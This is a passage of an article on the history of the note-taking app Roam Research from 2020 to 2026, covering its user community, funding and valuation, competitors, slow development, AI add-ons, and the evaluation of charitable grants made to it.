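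## The company from 2020 to 2026

At the start of 2020, Roam was a new program run by a few people. By September, investors had valued the company at $200 million. Excitement about Roam faded within about two years, but Roam Research was still selling and updating the program in 2026.

### The Roam cult

Roam's early users did much of its marketing for free. They traded tips on Twitter under the hashtag #RoamCult, where Koss found academics, engineers and artists calling the program a "second brain". One of them, software engineer Kyle Stratis, discovered the hashtag in spring 2020 and was soon searching his own notes before he tried Google. Nat Eliason sold a popular course on how to use Roam. The retrospective *What comes after Roam's renaissance* (2024) suggests that the program's difficulty helped create the market for such courses, because new users saw a nearly blank page with no guided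 tour and looked for tutorials.

Users also put up with unreliable service. In a 2020 thread on a forum for Mac users, *Roam Research for thinking and knowledge management*, one member reported that several people had just lost substantial amounts of work because Roam's servers couldn't keep up. The member, who said the team had two people at the time, kept using Roam anyway.

By September 2020 the company was charging for access. A copy of Roam Research's home page from 2024 lists a Pro plan at $15 a month or $165 a year, and a "Believer" plan at $500 for five years, which includes early access to new features. Researchers, people under 22 and people in financial distress could apply for scholarships. In May 2020 White-Sullivan had talked on 20VC about applying Tesla's sales strategy to Roam. Tesla started with expensive cars for enthusiasts, and the Believer plan seems to follow the same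 approach.

In September 2020, The Information reported that Roam had raised $9 million at a valuation of $200 million, about 25 times the median valuation for a seed round. The more than a dozen investors included Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the venture firms True Ventures and Lux Capital. Roam planned to spend the money on hiring and on finishing its mobile app. According to The Hustle, it had 11 staff and was already profitable.

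The start-up accelerator Y Combinator had earlier rejected White-Sullivan five times. *Investor-focused profile of note-taking service Roam Research* quotes a press profile suggesting that his application video may not have helped, since he sent it from the van he was living in to save money.

The valuation is limited evidence of the software's quality. The pandemic had sent office workers home, and investors were paying high prices for tools that promised to keep them organized. Notion, a rival that combines notes with databases, had raised $50 million at a $2 billion valuation in April, and Coda had raised $80 million at $636 million in August. Roam's valuation was also based on the price that a dozen or so investors paid for only about 4.5% of the company.

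### Probably two seed rounds

In January 2020, Habryka wrote in the comments on the Long-Term Future Fund's November report that White-Sullivan had just raised a seed round. Eight months later, The Information also described the $9 million as a seed round. These were probably separate investments.

The Information attributed the high valuations of companies like Roam to remote work, which had not yet taken off in January. Members of the Mac forum also discussed Roam's investors during 2020, in *Roam Research for thinking and knowledge management*. One remembered a venture capitalist praising the company a couple of months earlier, another remembered the name Chapter One, and a quick search turned up two different listings for the seed round. Start-ups sometimes raise a single round in stages, so the two reports could describe the beginning and end of the same round. Even then, the investors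 who bought in at the $200 million valuation presumably came later.

The size of the January round and the names of its investors don't seem to be public. These details matter for judging the grants because White-Sullivan credited the fund with helping him reach that round. The famous valuation came after Roam had spent most of a year attracting users. The fund's $30,000 could still have contributed to that valuation indirectly, by keeping Roam going until it had the money to serve those users.

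### What the rivals copied

Roam's success quickly attracted competitors. Koss's September 2020 list of alternatives already included Obsidian, which keeps notes as files on the user's own computer. Logseq built an open-source outliner with bidirectional links, and Notion added backlinks. In *Conor White-Sullivan*, dsebastien credits Roam with inspiring all three. The most direct imitator was Athens Research, which Matuschak describes in *Athens Research* as an open-source clone of Roam. Matuschak's response to the news that it had raised venture capital was "yikes". Athens had closed by the time of the 2024 retrospective.

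White-Sullivan criticized the clones in his 2023 interview with Metamuse, saying he knew of none that several people could use at once. He also complained that they lacked block references, but that is out of date at best. By March 2026, a member of the outlining forum who used several of these programs rated Roam and Logseq as the best at linking to individual blocks.

He said he had instead been working on a way for users to write a sequence of questions once, like the one about books he had tried on his friends, and have Roam show them the questions one at a time so that they could concentrate on answering. Programmers can write a single instruction that applies to every item in a list, and he wanted the same thing for thinking. He called this "a programming language for human cognition".

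It is an interesting idea and continues the ambitions of the white paper, but hardly anyone was asking for it. White-Sullivan said that he had built Roam largely to help himself cope with severe ADHD and a poor working memory. He also said he had trouble getting new hires, who were used to ordinary companies, to accept his way of working. He gave no date for the new features. The nearest thing in the company's later newsletters is Algorithms of Thought, an extension that *Roam Depot Gems* promoted in 2025. It offers ready-made prompts, such as one for splitting a proposal into what you agree with, what you reject and what is irrelevant.

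Collaboration in Roam also stalled, at least for some users. A commenter on the 2024 retrospective pointed out that Roam had no notifications for collaborators and no separate permissions for each page. People who shared a database therefore had to share everything in it, and most people's notes include things they would rather keep private. The commenter thought users had been excited about a new kind of social network, but that Roam's design kept it from becoming one.

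### The wait for a mobile app

The best-documented problem is slow development. Roam raised money in September 2020 partly to finish a mobile app. In February 2022 Shipper and O'Hare complained that there still wasn't a good way to use Roam on a phone. In March 2024 a much better app was in testing, but only for people on the five-year Believer plan. By May 2025 Roam Research's home page had badges for the Apple and Google app stores. In March 2026 a daily user on the outlining forum still found the app so slow that he preferred to open Roam in his phone's browser.

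Other work was slow as well. In *Roam Research Status?*, exatty95 (2024) asked the outlining forum whether Roam was keeping up with its rivals. Lucas replied that it was developing more slowly than Logseq and RemNote, another competitor. Chris Thompson, a paying customer who had stopped using the program, said Roam had tweeted only about sale prices for about six months.

Shipper gave a different main reason for leaving. He had always worried about where to put each note. Roam's links relieved the worry for a while, because he trusted them to bring the note back when he needed it. Then he noticed that he rarely looked at his old notes, and he started worrying again. He moved to a paper notebook, Apple Notes and a to-do app, though he kept some of his book notes in Roam. Eliason, who had taught the course, also went back to paper. If these two are typical, Roam lost some of its keenest users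 because they no longer wanted linked notes, and a faster mobile app would not have kept them.

### How large was the decline?

Nobody seems to have published figures for Roam's users, staff or revenue that would show a decline. The last known staff count is 11, from September 2020. The 2024 retrospective puts Roam in the "million ARR club", meaning subscriptions brought in at least $1 million a year, but gives no date or source.

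Searches for Roam Research's revenue can return figures for a different company called Roam, which sells virtual offices and is run by Howard Lerman. Sacra's *Roam* estimates that company's annual recurring revenue at $3.9 million in July 2026. A $95 million valuation that appears in the same searches is also for Lerman's company.

The remaining evidence is mostly impressions, plus a few small counts from users. Thompson observed in March 2024 that Roam's Reddit forum sometimes went two weeks without a new post, and that only two Roam extensions had more than 9,000 downloads. Another member replied that the community had moved to Slack, where people posted several messages a day and the developers joined in. That is still very little activity for a company with a $200 million valuation. But nobody took the same counts in 2020, so these figures don't show how activity changed over time.

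Public excitement seems to have collapsed. Whether the business shrank is much less certain, because the people who tweet about an app aren't the same group as those who pay for it. At Roam's prices, $1 million a year takes about 5,600 subscribers if they all pay monthly, or 10,000 if they are all Believers. That many loyal customers could keep a small company going indefinitely. Revenue of $1 million would still disappoint investors who had invested at a valuation of 200 times that revenue, and some of the talk of Roam's "fall" may reflect their expectations. The 2024 retrospective takes this view and argues that a small, committed following suits the product.

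Kyle Harrison, who writes the technology investing newsletter Investing 101, is one of those loyal customers. He discovered Roam during the first lockdown. About five years later, in *I Wish I Knew How To Quit Roam Research*, he wrote that he used it every hour and had tried Notion, Obsidian and even coding his own replacement with AI. He no longer recommends Roam to anyone, arguing that most people want a productivity app and that White-Sullivan isn't building one.

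### Roam in 2026

Roam is still on sale. CostBench's *All Roam Research Plans & Pricing* listed the same prices in August 2026 as the company's home page had in 2024: $15 a month, or $500 for the Believer plan. (The site also records a recent cut from $42, which is probably an error, since the home page already showed $15 in both 2024 and 2025.)

The company also maintains the program and publishes a newsletter, which it describes as fortnightly. Roam Research's *Updates, a Simple Workflow, and Community Spotlight* (2025) reported that complicated pages loaded faster, and in 2026 the newsletter announced callouts, which are colored boxes for tips and warnings. These changes are modest, as are some of its rivals'. Obsidian's *Changelog* (2026) for 2 September lists colored highlights and a new layout that shows files as cards in columns. Logseq was splitting into two versions, according to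 *What's New with Logseq DB* (2026). Lucas called Roam slow in 2024 but thought in 2026 that it was maturing nicely.

White-Sullivan probably still runs the company. Harrison described him as the man behind its vision around 2025, but there seems to be no public confirmation from 2026.

Much of the company's recent activity concerns AI. Its official *Roam MCP* software connects a user's notes to AI assistants such as Claude, which can then search, write and delete notes. The user has to approve the connection and can limit the assistant to reading. The company calls the software an early version and recommends making a backup first, because Roam has no undo history that can reverse a mass deletion.

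Most of the AI assistants that the company has promoted for use inside Roam are its users' work. Roam Research's *Live AI in practice (Part 2) + roamOS* shows how to write a research paper with an extension by Fabrice Gallet. Lucas found the extension "extremely capable" and thought Roam might be the only true outliner with a built-in AI chat that could edit the outline. Roam Research's *Roam Depot Gems* (2026) introduces Roam Copilot, which answers questions about the notes on the screen. Copilot requires users to have their own account with an AI provider.

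Gwern had predicted something like this in a comment on the 2024 retrospective, but he doubted that Roam would do it. He argued that older note-taking programs leave all the thinking to the user and add the work of organizing notes. AI could suggest connections and corrections, and the user would only have to approve them. He expected the full benefit to require a new program designed around AI, and he doubted that Roam's community would accept that. At least some of its users have welcomed AI, and a few have built the tools themselves. But they have added these tools to the old design, which Gwern thought would not bring the full benefit.

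### Did existential-risk researchers keep using it?

There is little evidence of who was still using Roam. Its home page lists DeepMind and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports research on existential risk, among the organizations whose people trust the program, and includes a testimonial from a member of OpenAI's technical staff. But the company had clearly not revised the page in a long time. The list was identical in 2024 and 2025 and appeared next to a quotation from Constantin that dates from 2019 or earlier. The 2025 copy also described apps as "Coming Soon" below the badges for the app stores.

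A commenter on the 2024 retrospective, who appears to be Constantin, wrote that she used Roam every day as a permanent diary and also kept a public Roam for interesting links. "Roam doesn't make me smarter", she said, but it made her more consistent and helped her notice which thoughts she kept returning to. *links 1/27/26* (2026), apparently by the same user, contains links from a public Roam that was still in use in January 2026. Its writer has evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of work on existential risk.

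Of the other commenters on LessWrong, one now kept all his notes in a flash-card program, which made him review them, and another still used Roam as a very long to-do list. TsviBT had a more basic objection, which he had once put to White-Sullivan. He argued that anyone who wants to improve thinking with software should first learn to watch their own thinking closely, then become very good at thinking, for example by publishing respected technical research, and only then ask which steps software could have sped up. White-Sullivan did watch his own thinking, but the problems he noticed were mainly with memory and attention. Software that solves those problems may not do much for a researcher stuck on a hard technical question.

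No public evaluation of the Roam grants seems to exist. The closest is Nuño Sempere's 2021 review, *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, which he wrote at Gooen's suggestion. It covers 23 grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, so it does not include Roam's. Sempere judged that 11 of the 23 had done at least as well as expected and six had not, and he found too little information on the other six.

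Sempere worked mainly from quick web searches, which would have made Roam look like a great success in 2021. But he was cautious about judging grants by this kind of success. He noted that Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had gained a much larger audience since his grant, but said the grant's value probably depended on whether the videos produced researchers or donors, which was still uncertain.
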